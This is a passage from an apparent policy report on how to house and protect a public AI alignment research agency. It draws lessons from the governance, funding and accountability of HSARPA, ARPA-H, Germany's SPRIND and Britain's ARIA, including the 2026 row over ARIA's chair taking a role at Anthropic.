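Another research unit in homeland security got much more funding after it left the directorate, which suggests that the department was not simply the wrong place for long-term research. In 2005 a presidential directive created the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, which took over the directorate's work on detecting nuclear and radiological material and soon reported directly to the head of the department. According to Shea and Morgan, this work had $123 million in 2005, while the new office had $318 million in 2006 and $481 million in 2007.

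Some of the increase probably went to detectors, and few officials would have wanted to look weak on nuclear terrorism. Still, members of Congress thought the office's position in government mattered. The Obama administration tried twice to move the office's longer-term research back into the directorate, and Congress refused both times. The House Appropriations Committee worried that this research would lose support there, because the directorate had shifted toward "quicker payoff investments".

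From 1977 to 2000, the Department of Energy had a small division for novel, high-risk energy research, with a budget of $10–11 million a year in the mid-1990s. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the division sat firmly inside the department's structure, had to follow ordinary civil-service rules and never achieved "transformational" results. The department merged it into another programme in 1995 and later cancelled several of its projects. ARPA-E, in the same department, has done much better with its own law and appropriation.

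These comparisons involve only a few agencies, and the successful ones also had more political support. But they suggest that an agency inside a department needs its own budget and a short reporting line to the person in charge, neither of which HSARPA had.

### The argument over ARPA-H

By the time President Biden proposed ARPA-H in 2021, everyone in the debate could point to HSARPA as a warning. They disagreed about whether the National Institutes of Health (NIH), America's main funder of medical research, would be a good parent agency.

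The administration asked for $6.5 billion to start ARPA-H and wanted it inside NIH. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, and Eric Lander, the president's science adviser, argued with colleagues for placing it there in *ARPA-H* (2021). They thought its goals fell squarely within NIH's mission, and that being there would help its managers work with other medical researchers and avoid paying for the same projects twice.

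Critics of placing ARPA-H inside NIH thought NIH was the problem the new agency was supposed to solve. NIH awards most of its money through panels of scientists, who tend to prefer safer proposals. Research experts warned that the NIH bureaucracy could doom ARPA-H before it began, according to STAT's *Lawmakers and a Pelosi aide turn lobbyist to push for new health agency's independence*. Two senior House Democrats, Rosa DeLauro and Anna Eshoo, also pushed for the agency to be independent of NIH.

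Funding concerns made the argument worse. According to AAMC's *HHS Secretary Outlines ARPA-H Plan, Other Budget Priorities*, Biden's 2023 budget proposed a large increase for ARPA-H and very little extra for NIH. Members of Congress worried that the new agency would take money from existing research. A parent agency has little reason to defend a new agency that it expects to take its funding.

In March 2022 Congress provided $1 billion and gave the health secretary, Xavier Becerra, 30 days to decide where in his department to put ARPA-H. He chose NIH but had ARPA-H's director report to him. He told lawmakers that ARPA-H could "break away from the tethers of governance" at NIH and still use its payroll, accounting and personnel offices, according to Government Executive (2022). Eshoo called the decision "an opportunity squandered" in the *Eshoo Statement on Becerra Placing ARPA-H in NIH*.

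The House then passed a bill to make ARPA-H a separate agency within the health department. A Senate bill kept it in NIH but would have put its headquarters well away from Washington. The law that Congress passed at the end of 2022 largely confirmed Becerra's arrangement and added some distance from NIH. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)* (2023) sets out the main rules:

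- ARPA-H is formally part of NIH, but its director reports to the health secretary.
- It must have offices in at least three parts of the country and cannot be on NIH's campus.
- The director cannot hire people who worked at NIH in the previous three years, unless they are uniquely qualified.
- ARPA-H does not have to use NIH's peer review, and its budget request must propose an appropriation separate from NIH's.
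- The president appoints the director for four years, with one possible renewal.
- The director can give Congress personal views without clearing them with other officials.

ARPA-H's first director, Renee Wegrzyn, a former DARPA program manager, found NIH useful. NIH staff handled computers and security checks while hers recruited program managers, and she described her agency as a start-up that could "lean on the NIH". This is decent evidence for Becerra's side, although an independent agency could also have paid NIH for those services.

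ARPA-H was less separate from NIH in practice than on paper. Its first budget request after the law passed went to Congress as part of NIH's, and the Congressional Research Service questioned whether Congress had intended that. The National Cancer Institute, already part of NIH, had a stronger position. It has direct access to the president and sends the president a budget proposal every year without needing approval from NIH or the health department, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A health-oriented ARPA could help the U.S. address challenges like antimicrobial resistance*.

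### ARPA-H since 2025

Almost all of these rules protected ARPA-H from NIH, but the threat in 2025 came from the White House. McKenzie's *ARPA-H Director Fired by Trump Administration* (2025) reports that the administration fired Wegrzyn on 14 February, less than four weeks after President Trump took office. She had more than a year left in her four-year term. A health department spokesperson made no complaint about her work and said that agencies' leaders often change "to align with the incoming president's priorities."

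Jason Roos then served as ARPA-H's acting director for eight months. During that time, the agency's data chief left because he disagreed with the administration's retreat from mRNA vaccines, according to Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H data chief departs over disagreement with mRNA vaccine rollback*. The White House also proposed a very large cut to ARPA-H's budget, as Discoveries in Health Policy's *ARPA-H Gets New Leader* (2025) notes. Congress had given the agency about $4 billion under Wegrzyn, well short of the $6.5 billion Biden initially wanted.

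The new director, Alicia Jackson, took office on 20 October 2025. She does not look like someone chosen to dismantle the agency, since she had been deputy director of DARPA's biological technologies office and had founded a company that works on women's health during menopause. Three weeks after she started, she spoke at a press conference on new government guidance about hormone replacement therapy. She had relevant expertise, but speaking there was a job for the department rather than a research agency, and a director who answers to the health secretary would find such requests hard to refuse.

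The new director's early priorities suggest more continuity than people might have expected after the dismissal. GovCIO's *New ARPA-H Director Outlines Cybersecurity, Innovation Agenda* puts hospital cybersecurity at the top of her list, and ARPA-H had started that work under Wegrzyn. The agency also announced major cancer projects in the autumn of 2025. The president replaced the director and tried to shrink the budget, but there is no clear sign that he turned ARPA-H away from medical breakthroughs, which most politicians want. The departure over mRNA vaccines is a better guide to what happens when a field of research becomes politically unwelcome.

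ARPA-H would probably not have been safer from political change if its director had reported to the head of NIH, since presidents choose that person too. A fully separate agency would have had the same weakness unless Congress had restricted the president's power to remove its director. Having the director report to the health secretary solved the problem of bureaucracy, which people were arguing about in 2022, but did very little to protect the agency from changes of government.

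### What a parent gives and what it wants

A powerful parent department can give an agency money, staff, users for its results and a senior politician to argue for it. In return, the agency usually has to support the department's mission. This arrangement has suited DARPA because it shares the Pentagon's purpose. HSARPA fared worse, because its department's needs shaped its research but it received little of the department's money.

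A separate body is more likely to keep its purpose, because nobody above it would want its staff for everyday work. But it has to win every budget argument by itself. Its closure would not embarrass a minister in the same way, and larger organisations may see its budget as money they could have received. Alignment research also has few organised beneficiaries to lobby for it, whereas patients' groups can lobby for ARPA-H.

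No ministry exists to align AI systems, so an alignment agency would have to sit within one that has another purpose. The table lists the likely advantages and pressures of five possible hosts, inferred from what such organisations do.

| Host | What it could offer | What it would tend to want |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | Large budgets, secure computers and a ready user | Systems that work in combat, and secrecy about their flaws |
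| Business ministry | Close contact with AI companies | Growth, exports and wider use of AI |
| Centre of government | Access to the head of government and influence over other departments | Quick answers to current political problems |
| Standards body | Technical credibility and working relationships with industry | Measurements that companies will accept |
| Science funder | Experience with open, long-term research | Work that other scientists rate highly |

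A defence ministry would be the easiest place to find steady money, and secrecy might be less of a problem than it seems. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, keeps most of its work unclassified and lets researchers publish, according to Bonvillian. Foreign scientists can take part. But its programme managers can't start until they get high-level security clearances, which takes months and sometimes more than a year. IARPA also works only for intelligence agencies. An alignment programme could accept the delay, but serving one customer would be a serious problem if that customer wanted to control its own AI systems and cared little whether others could control theirs.

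In a **business ministry**, alignment research would compete with policies whose benefits are much easier to see. Officials might support research that made customers trust British AI products, which could include good work on reliability. They would be less interested in evidence that a promising product should not be sold. ARIA now answers to a ministry of this kind.

The **centre of government**, where AISI now sits, seems better suited to a small team that tests models and gives warnings than to ten years of theoretical research. Being there could help alignment researchers if they ever need to tell a prime minister something urgent. But they could face daily pressure much like HSARPA's and spend most of their time on this month's model or this week's incident. Their programme would also depend heavily on one leader's interest.

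A **standards body**'s purpose is fairly close to part of alignment, since both need reliable ways to measure what a system does. Its staff are used to technical arguments and may be less interested in political ones. But standards work best when people already agree on what to measure, and alignment researchers often do not. A body that depends on companies' cooperation would also be slow to adopt a test that most of their models failed. Sitting inside a technical agency may also give little protection from politicians, since being part of NIST did not stop the White House from intervening in CAISI.

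A **science funder** would have the least reason to turn alignment research toward weapons or economic growth, but it would probably be too cautious. Reviewers from larger fields might regard alignment as speculative, as Lighthill regarded much of AI, or they might reward scientifically impressive AI research whether or not it made systems safer. A law like ARPA-H's could partly address this by giving an alignment agency its own budget, its own staff and an exemption from the funder's peer review.

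For the long-term research itself, a science funder with those rules seems the best of the five. It would still be weak at getting companies or governments to use the results, so the agency would need strong links with a regulator or testing body elsewhere. Wegrzyn's dismissal shows that the agency's director would need protection from the government as well as from the funder, such as a fixed term that ministers could end only for misconduct or failure to do the job.

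## What did Germany's 2023 law change for SPRIND?

The law let SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, decide which projects to fund without asking ministries to approve each one. It also gave the agency more freedom over pay, investments and unspent money. But the federal government still owns SPRIND, funds it from a yearly budget and can ask it to run particular programmes. In October 2026 SPRIND launched a €500 million nuclear fusion programme at the research ministry's request.

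### What held SPRIND back

In August 2018, the German cabinet decided to create SPRIND. The agency opened in Leipzig in December 2019 as a limited company owned entirely by the state. Like ARIA, it can work in any field. Its remit covers innovations that open new markets by changing or replacing existing products, or that can "solve important technological, social, or ecological problems", in a translation by the Law Library of Congress (2024). Alignment research seems to qualify on the second ground.

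The cabinet's 2018 plan promised SPRIND unusual freedom. In *Sachverständigenanhörung im Ausschuss für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung*, the agency's director, Rafael Laguna de la Vera (2023), reminded MPs that the plan would let SPRIND carry over its full budget from year to year and make pay decisions without outside approval. Two months after the cabinet's decision, the federal audit office criticised the plan. It wanted recipients to repay support for research close to the market, and it opposed a special fund for the agency because it thought the ordinary budget was more transparent. According to Laguna de la Vera, the ministries applied this advice directly.

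SPRIND therefore had one main way to put large sums into a project. It founded a wholly owned subsidiary, then asked the ministries to give the subsidiary a loan. Inventors who already had companies had to work alongside the subsidiary and negotiate over who would own the results. Inventors complained of having too little influence after putting in private money, according to the official explanation of the draft law in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Arbeitsweise der Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (2023). Ministries also had to approve each project's funding, which took time.

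SPRIND received its money in yearly instalments, although high-risk projects rarely keep to a yearly plan. It usually didn't know its budget for the following year for certain until November, and an annual freeze on 20% of the money made planning harder still. German budget rules also generally stop organisations that depend on federal grants from paying staff more than comparable federal employees. Michael Bruno Klein, the head of a federation of industrial research associations, told the hearing that this limit kept very good people away. AiF (2023), his federation's press release, reports his advice to hire the best people, trust them and pay them well.

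Other reviewers agreed with the director. Uwe Cantner's *Konsequente Entfesselung der SPRIND* called for freeing the agency completely from its constraints. Cantner chaired the government's expert commission on research and innovation, which saw the law as a chance to move German research policy away from risk aversion and close control. Even the then research minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, made the same point when she told parliament that nobody can jump with lead on their feet.

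These rules slowed SPRIND but did not stop its work. By November 2023 its staff of about 50 had looked at more than 1,300 proposals and founded 13 subsidiaries, each due to receive €20 million to €80 million over five years. SPRIND was spending about €170 million on projects that year, and choosing and managing them cost only about €7 million.

### What the law allows

The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz* (2023), or SPRIND Freedom Act, took effect on 30 December 2023. Section 1 gives SPRIND public powers, so it can award government grants in its own name. It can also lend money, buy shares in companies and commission research. A contract with the research and economics ministries sets out the details, including the criteria for choosing projects. These criteria include technical risk, economic effects and the quality of the team.

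Parliament added an economic aim to section 1, under which SPRIND should act so that new products, processes or services create value, particularly in Germany and Europe. Alignment research would meet this aim most easily if it made AI products more reliable.

Under section 3, the federal budget may let SPRIND carry over unspent money, up to 30% of its project funds. The official explanation is that a delay in one risky project should not take money from another, but that sensible planning makes a full carry-over unnecessary. The carry-over rule allows much less than the cabinet originally promised, but it is still more flexible than ARIA's yearly grant.

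Half of what SPRIND earns by selling shares or intellectual property should also go back into breakthrough innovation. Laguna de la Vera had asked to keep all of it, to make the agency less dependent on the yearly budget. The difference has hardly mattered so far, because by June 2026 SPRIND's only income from outside the federal budget was about €250,000 from a University of Chicago competition.

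Section 4 of the law lets SPRIND found subsidiaries without the usual approval and buy up to 25% of another company without federal consent. For larger stakes, the finance ministry is treated as having consented unless it objects within four weeks. If it objects, it has three months from the complete application to decide.

The government's draft had given the finance ministry three months from the start and treated its silence as consent only for investments of up to €10 million. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2023) explains that MPs shortened the deadline so that SPRIND could negotiate with more certainty. By June 2026 no SPRIND investment had needed the ministry's approval, so the change had not yet made any difference.

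Section 5 of the law lets SPRIND allow higher pay for its own staff, and at its subsidiaries and companies it partly owns, if there are "compelling reasons". Private companies that receive its grants or loans get the same flexibility for five years. The limit was two years in the draft, but MPs pointed out that companies might then have to cut salaries halfway through a project. The government keeps some control because, according to its explanation of the law, exceptions must follow a staffing plan approved by the supervisory board and the state as owner.

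**Procurement and state aid.** The law does not exempt SPRIND from procurement rules, though the UK Parliament exempted ARIA. SPRIND runs its competitions, called Challenges, through pre-commercial procurement, in which it pays several teams to develop rival solutions before there is a product to buy. Teams that fall behind drop out at each stage. Participants told evaluators that this was flexible and suited the market, so procurement rules may be a smaller obstacle than they seem. SPRIND's investments must also comply with EU state-aid rules, which limit public support for companies. A German law could not have removed those rules.

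### Who supervises it now?

Section 2 makes the research ministry responsible for legal and functional supervision of SPRIND. Legal supervision covers whether SPRIND obeys the law. Functional supervision would normally also let a ministry judge whether a decision was sensible, but under section 2 it should concentrate on whether SPRIND has suitable procedures and uses money economically. According to the official explanation, the ministry does not need to approve or forbid individual projects and should respect SPRIND's operational independence. It can still demand any information it wants.

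Laguna de la Vera and Klein both opposed functional supervision because SPRIND already had a supervisory board. The research, economics and finance ministries each have a seat on it, two more seats are meant for members of parliament, and up to five are meant for people from science, business and other parts of society. There is a reasonable case for functional supervision, since a company that uses state powers to hand out public money should have a minister who answers for it. MPs kept the supervision but ordered a review of whether it worked.

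Fraunhofer ISI's *Evaluation of the technical supervision of the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovations* describes this review, which ran from February to December 2025 and included interviews and a visit to a board meeting. The Bundesregierung's *Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (2026) contains the government's official answers to MPs from the far-right AfD. The MPs summarise the review as finding the supervision unnecessary because it had no recognisable extra benefit. The government did not dispute this or say whether it would change the law. It said the ministry and SPRIND were working on a paper on how they would cooperate.

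As SPRIND's only shareholder, the state can also overturn or change supervisory board decisions that it considers contrary to the federal interest. The government said in June 2026 that it had never done so. British ministers have no such general power over ARIA.

### What has happened since 2023

SPRIND has grown quickly under the new law. These figures come from the government's answers of June 2026:

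| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project proposals received | 343 | 447 | 686 |
| Reviews completed, as a share of those planned | 75% | 78% | 64% |
| Proposals judged to have breakthrough potential | 7.4% | 4.4% | 16.7% |
| Investment | Not listed | €259 million | €401 million |

Investment rose by 55% in 2025 but remained well below the €700 million a year that Germany's academy of engineering, acatech, had suggested for about the agency's sixth year. SPRIND made little use of its new financial tools at first. Shares, loans convertible into shares, and grants came to €17.7 million in 2024 and €37.5 million in 2025, less than a tenth of the total each year.

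It is harder to show that the law made SPRIND faster. The first outside evaluation, which Fraunhofer ISI and the consultancy Technopolis completed with a law firm in December 2024, found that review times had already fallen considerably between 2020–21 and 2022–23, before the law. In 2025 SPRIND fell further behind its target of completing 80% of planned reviews, probably because the number of proposals had doubled in two years. Still, no longer needing the ministries to approve each project must have saved some time. The evaluators also judged the old subsidiaries mostly unsuitable for breakthrough innovation, because these became research companies with little commercial activity. They thought that investing directly in existing companies would avoid many of the problems.

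SPRIND seems willing to stop projects. By April 2026 it had supported 314 and declined to continue funding 172 of them after concluding that they would not achieve a breakthrough. The government does not explain the jump in the share of promising proposals, which could reflect better applicants or lower standards.

SPRIND's projects show some early signs of commercial success. In a December 2025 survey, 81 project teams reported revenue totaling about €71 million that year. Teams had also raised an average of about €2.80 in private money for every public euro. But 73 of the 235 teams did not reply, and the survey cannot show what those that did would have raised without SPRIND.

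### A new government and its fusion programme

Friedrich Merz became chancellor in May 2025, leading a coalition of his Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats. Both parties had supported the SPRIND law in committee in 2023, when the Christian Democrats were in opposition, so the new government had little reason to oppose the agency. The government moved education out of the research ministry and added space policy, and the reorganised ministry took over supervising SPRIND.

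The government also set new priorities for research. DLR Projektträger's *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, the annual report of an organisation that manages research grants, describes innovation, competitiveness and technological sovereignty as central to the government's High-Tech Agenda. Fusion is one of the agenda's flagship projects. In *Nächster Schritt zum Fusionskraftwerk*, SPRIND announced on 7 October 2026 that it would run a fusion programme for the research ministry, with €500 million until 2029 and possibly up to €2.5 billion in the longer term.

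The programme uses SPRIND's methods to pursue the ministry's goal. Companies compete to design a demonstration power plant, outside experts check whether they have reached each milestone, and any company that misses one loses its support. Laguna de la Vera welcomed the programme as a new and bolder approach. If SPRIND spends the €500 million evenly from 2027 to 2029, the programme will cost about €167 million a year, roughly two-fifths of what the agency invested in 2025.

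Section 1 of the law lets SPRIND carry out work commissioned by the federal government alongside the projects it chooses itself. Other ministries can also propose topics. The Bundesumweltministerium (2026), the environment ministry, announced its first joint Challenge with SPRIND in October, on using AI and microorganisms to turn waste into chemicals and materials.

Funding fusion does not clearly redirect SPRIND's work. Fusion is risky and potentially transformative, as SPRIND's projects are supposed to be, and energy already accounted for 26% of the agency's funding commitments. The fusion money comes from a special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality, so it does not obviously reduce the budget for other projects.

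The evaluators had warned about this kind of pressure. They thought SPRIND was right to stay open to any topic, but saw a risk that politicians with different interests would all expect it to serve them. They considered it essential that SPRIND decide independently what to fund, and that it refuse work that did not clearly fit its mission and that other organisations could do. Science|Business' *Germany’s Sprind innovation agency* (2025) also reported that questions remained about its political independence. Fusion probably fits the mission, but SPRIND will find it difficult to refuse when a ministry that can offer such a large programme proposes something that doesn't.

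### Faster decisions, same owner

The 2023 law mostly removed administrative obstacles between SPRIND and the people it funds. It changed SPRIND's relationship with the government much less. The law sets no minimum budget and does not forbid another freeze like the annual 20% one. When AfD MPs asked how the government or parliament could recover, cut or reallocate money already approved for SPRIND, the federal government cited budget and contract law, its seats on the board and especially its position as sole shareholder.

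The same MPs asked whether some of SPRIND's projects were "ideologically driven" and how much the agency spent on climate. The government replied that it knew of no "sustainability projects" at SPRIND, which funds possible breakthroughs. A broad purpose helps an agency answer such challenges, as it did for ARPA-E, but would not stop SPRIND from dropping an alignment programme.

Limits on an agency's purpose are also easy to lose if they are not in the law. The cabinet created SPRIND for civilian uses in 2018, but the 2023 law does not repeat that restriction. SPRIND has since run two competitions on stopping drones, using less than 0.2% of its committed funds. Both airports and armies need protection from drones, so this is hardly a turn to weapons research. But nothing in the 2023 law would prevent a future government from directing SPRIND toward such research.

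SPRIND may face a harder test in 2029, when the next regular federal election is due. The government's explanation of the law describes the agency as initially planned for ten years, which also end that year. The law itself has no expiry date, but it does not guarantee that SPRIND will stay open.

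## What do ARIA's exemptions cost in accountability?

ARIA does not have to answer freedom-of-information requests or follow the ordinary rules on public contracts. Auditors and MPs can still examine parts of its work, people can request environmental information under a separate law, and ARIA voluntarily publishes a lot about its programmes. But outsiders would struggle to find out why ARIA changed a programme or who influenced the decision, and they would need to know both if somebody were redirecting alignment research.

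### The two exemptions and the remaining checks

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone the right to ask a British public body for recorded information, such as emails, reports and minutes. Parliament did not add ARIA to the bodies the Act covers. The Act does cover ARIA's sponsoring department and the universities ARIA funds, so a determined journalist can sometimes obtain ARIA's correspondence from them. It does not cover the private companies ARIA funds.

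Procurement rules normally require a public body to advertise a large contract, treat bidders equally and announce who won. A losing bidder can sue if the body breaks the rules. ARIA can buy equipment and research services without following these rules. DARPA has similar freedom when it uses "other transactions", but it must answer requests under the US Freedom of Information Act.

Several other checks still apply to ARIA. The last column of this table is inferred from what each one covers.

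| Check | What it can reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit by the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office | Inaccurate accounts, improper spending and waste | A gradual change in the purpose of the research |
| Annual report and accounts | Spending by research area, board changes and main risks | Anything ARIA chooses to leave out |
| Parliamentary ombudsman | Unfair treatment of a person or organisation | Problems that nobody complains about |
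| Select committees | Leaders' explanations of their decisions | Decisions that MPs have not heard about |
| Environmental-information rules | Documents about the environment | Most AI research |

Some of these checks are slow. Chi Onwurah's Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee held its first hearing on ARIA in September 2025, more than two and a half years after the agency opened. *Oral evidence* (2025) records Ilan Gur, then chief executive, telling MPs that frequent hearings would probably be boring because breakthroughs take time. Matt Clifford, then the chair, said the Act's reference to risk helped ARIA deal with the National Audit Office. Allowing for risk is reasonable when Parliament expects the agency to fail often, but it also makes it harder for auditors to tell whether a failure came from bad judgement or bad luck.

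### The argument in 2021

When the government introduced the bill, Times Higher Education reported, it said the freedom-of-information exemption was meant to save ARIA's staff time on requests and protect Britain's competitive advantage. Freedom from the usual contracting standards was meant to let ARIA buy what it needed "at speeds rivalling a private investment firm".

The Campaign for Freedom of Information, a pressure group, opposed ARIA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. Labour and the Scottish National Party tried to bring ARIA under the Act in the Commons, and Baroness Chapman argued for more transparency in the Lords. None of their amendments on this became law. Some MPs also disliked the procurement exemption, which came a year after ministers had awarded large Covid-19 contracts without ordinary competition.

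The government's point about competitive advantage is weak, because the Freedom of Information Act already lets public bodies withhold trade secrets, information that others gave them in confidence, and many findings from research still under way. Saving time is a better reason to exempt an agency with fewer than a hundred staff. But under the Act, a body like ARIA could refuse any request that would take more than 18 hours to answer, and even parish councils with one part-time clerk have to comply with it.

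ARIA's tolerance of failure is another argument for the exemption. A programme director might be less willing to back a risky project if a newspaper could later print the reviewers' harshest comments. Officials who expect their emails to become public may also write less down. Both effects are plausible, though DARPA has taken many risks under a freedom-of-information law.

### The dispute over environmental information

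ARIA is subject to the Environmental Information Regulations 2004, which began as European Union law and give people a separate right to information about the environment. Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025) suggests that nobody in government realised this might be an issue when ARIA was set up, although Parliament could have excluded it from these rules too.

The journalists Peter Geoghegan and Lucas Amin used the regulations on 5 August 2024 to ask ARIA about its Scoping Our Planet project. The project gives research teams up to £500,000 each to fill gaps in measurements of the Earth's climate, for example with sensors that identify methane emissions. ARIA replied that, after "careful consideration", it had decided the information they requested was not environmental information. The journalists asked for an internal review, which ARIA said its chief executive would lead.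 On 23 October ARIA gave the same answer.

Geoghegan and Amin then went to the Information Commissioner, who enforces both sets of rules. On 18 February 2025, ARIA wrote to tell them that the commissioner's office considered the project's research outputs to be environmental information. ARIA then released substantial detail about the work it was funding, including climate and emissions models.

Prospect's columnist, a former government lawyer on freedom of information, calls ARIA's argument absurd. The columnist blames it partly on public bodies' habit of answering unwelcome requests by denying that the law applies, and partly on a belief in central government that such information should stay private. The columnist is openly hostile to ARIA, but the letters support the main complaint. ARIA spent more than six months resisting a request about climate measurement, one of the least sensitive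 subjects it funds. The exemption also didn't save much staff time in this case if the chief executive had to review the refusal.

The regulations would rarely help someone investigating an AI programme. They might cover a computing project's electricity and water use, but probably not ARIA's reasons for dropping part of an alignment programme. An outsider therefore probably could not ask the Information Commissioner to intervene if ARIA refused to give those reasons.

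### A committee that can speak but cannot stop work

ARIA was much more open about Exploring Climate Cooling, its most controversial programme. Gur told MPs that the exemptions were "not a mandate to operate in secret". Every programme director publishes an early statement of what a programme might try to do, called a thesis, and invites comments on it. Directors also must consider ethical questions before asking for approval to launch.

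ARIA went further for climate cooling. After early feedback, the programme's director limited what applicants could propose and created an oversight committee of independent international experts. The committee reviewed every proposal ARIA planned to fund and made recommendations to Gur, who made the final decision. Its members could ask for any information about the projects, and they could raise concerns publicly at any time without ARIA's permission.

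Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, asked whether the committee could stop a project. Gur said it could not, and called this "very important". He thought a committee with a veto would have to be conservative and settle for what all its members could accept, which would narrow the range of research ARIA funds. For the same reason, the board's own ethics committee hears how ARIA has handled each programme but does not decide what goes ahead. Gardner replied that some people in AI ethics want a definite point at which somebody can say no, but she accepted that Gur had explained his reasons.

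Gur's argument fits the evidence from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, where novel proposals fared worse after panels discussed them. It is less convincing for research that could do irreversible harm, because a public warning might come too late.

The arrangement seems well suited to detecting redirection, which usually takes months or years. An alignment programme could give a few independent researchers the same access and let them tell the public if they thought its money was going to capability research. They would not need a veto, which would let them block good but unpopular work. A minister who wanted to change the programme would also have less to gain from putting allies among them, although allies could still keep quiet about redirection.

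However, ARIA set up the climate-cooling committee voluntarily. The Act does not require one, so ARIA could run its next controversial programme without any outside committee. The description of the committee's powers also comes from Gur, who had an interest in presenting them favourably.

### The chair's job at Anthropic

In 2026 ARIA faced a conflict of interest involving its chair, Clifford. Officials learned on 31 July that he intended to take a job at Anthropic, according to McDonald (2026), a letter from the science minister to Onwurah. They assessed whether he could remain chair, and in August they agreed on limits with the department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would stop the company from gaining an advantage from information he received at ARIA.

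The public heard about the job on 2 September, almost five weeks after officials did. Clifford was to lead Anthropic's work with governments outside North America, in its 70-person policy team, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said this would not conflict with his work at ARIA.

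Onwurah disagreed. In a letter of 4 September to the minister for AI, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she described the post as a "global lobbying role". She wrote that keeping both jobs created a "clear conflict of interest", because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked four questions:

- How had the government made sure that people could have confidence in ARIA's independence?
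- What assessment had it carried out before agreeing that Clifford could stay?
- What would prevent him from sharing commercially valuable information, even by accident?
- Would the government ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal, which means staying out of particular decisions?

Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. According to Stan's *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026), The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford presented the decision as his own. Stan thinks the facts fit either version. A second Commons committee, the Business and Trade Committee, asked for urgent information that day in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026).

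He did not leave immediately. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a replacement, according to Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. Onwurah called the resignation the right decision but said that "important questions remain". The department set new limits for the two months:

1. Clifford had to stay out of discussions and decisions that could affect the AI industry in ways that gave Anthropic a disproportionate benefit.
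2. He could not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and ARIA had to make sure that nobody shared sensitive information about the company or the AI industry inappropriately.
3. ARIA and Anthropic could not agree any partnerships.
4. He could not use his position to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
5. He had to consider whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with his duties as chair, and raise any concerns early.

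ARIA also had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using these limits.

Only the ban on partnerships would be easy for an outsider to check. The other limits relied heavily on Clifford's judgement, and "disproportionate" is a vague test. For example, a programme that made AI hardware much cheaper would help Anthropic, but also its competitors. A chair who avoided every such decision would miss some of the most important discussions at ARIA.

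McDonald considered the limits comprehensive, but he asked officials to look for ways to strengthen how the new department handles conflicts of interest. Onwurah had asked what kind of conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve. McDonald's letter did not answer that question, which was the most useful of hers for future cases.

The government does not appear to have announced a successor to Clifford. On 1 December 2026, more than three weeks after he was due to leave, ARIA's *Our team* listed six non-executive board members and no chair.

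No evidence has emerged that Clifford used ARIA to favour Anthropic. The affair also does not show that ARIA is too independent of ministers, because the department appoints the chair and its officials approved the arrangement. Fisher told peers that "Aria did not have a role in that decision", according to Times Higher Education. She added that ARIA's chair must not have a conflict of interest that impedes the agency.

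The exemption from the Freedom of Information Act probably made little difference either, since the Act covers the department. MPs obtained a resignation within days of learning about the job, but they learned about it from a public announcement, and a less prominent role might have gone unnoticed. Officials had been willing to rely on recusal, and there is little reason to think they would have reconsidered without public criticism.

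### Would anyone notice capture?

An agency is captured when it starts to serve the companies or insiders it deals with instead of the public. ARIA has many links to the AI industry, of which Clifford's were the most visible. Max Jaderberg, a board member, is president of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, advises ARIA. Gur told MPs that the advisers have no part in governance and do not see confidential information.

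These links are not evidence of capture, since much AI expertise is in companies and an agency that excluded everyone with industry ties would have trouble judging proposals. But the more such ties an agency has, the more useful it is that outsiders can check its decisions.

Programme directors may be a bigger concern than advisers, because they choose the research and will need new jobs within a few years. ARIA bars them from funding anything in which they have a financial interest, but in September 2025 it had no finished rule on directors joining organisations they had funded. Kit Malthouse asked what would happen if a director left for a company they had given £10 million. Gur said ARIA was developing a policy that would require directors to declare such job talks immediately and withdraw from related decisions. He planned to take it to the board about four weeks later, but was not sure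 the board would approve it then.

Even a good rule on job talks would miss some of the problem, because a director could favour research that a likely employer wants long before any conversation about a job. ARIA's distance from ministers means that no official reviews the choice, and its exemption from freedom of information law means that a journalist cannot use that law to request the emails behind it.

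ARIA responds that it is already open about its work. Clifford told MPs that it had taken "one of the most radically transparent approaches" of any organisation of its type, and that he preferred this to ARIA being subject to the Act but publishing much less. Gur added that ARIA was small enough for its 16 programme directors and chief executive to explain every project between them. The public information about ARIA's awards does allow some scrutiny. At the same hearing, MPs had figures showing that more than half of its funding went to London and the south-east of England and only 0.8% to the West Midlands. Gur could not readily explain the second figure and said ARIA should look into it.

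Clifford left out a third possibility, that ARIA could publish as much as it does now and also answer freedom of information requests. Its published theses and awards show what it decided, but signs of capture might be in the proposals it rejected or in messages from a company before a programme changed. ARIA gave technical reasons for changing parts of Safeguarded AI, and those may well fully explain the changes, but an outsider who doubted them would have no right to see ARIA's internal documents.

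To look for ties between DARPA's managers and the people they funded, Ebrahimi and colleagues needed to know who received the money. Anyone could begin a similar check on ARIA from its published awards. Goldstein and Kearney needed much more to judge ARPA-E's managers, including the rejected proposals and the reviewers' scores.

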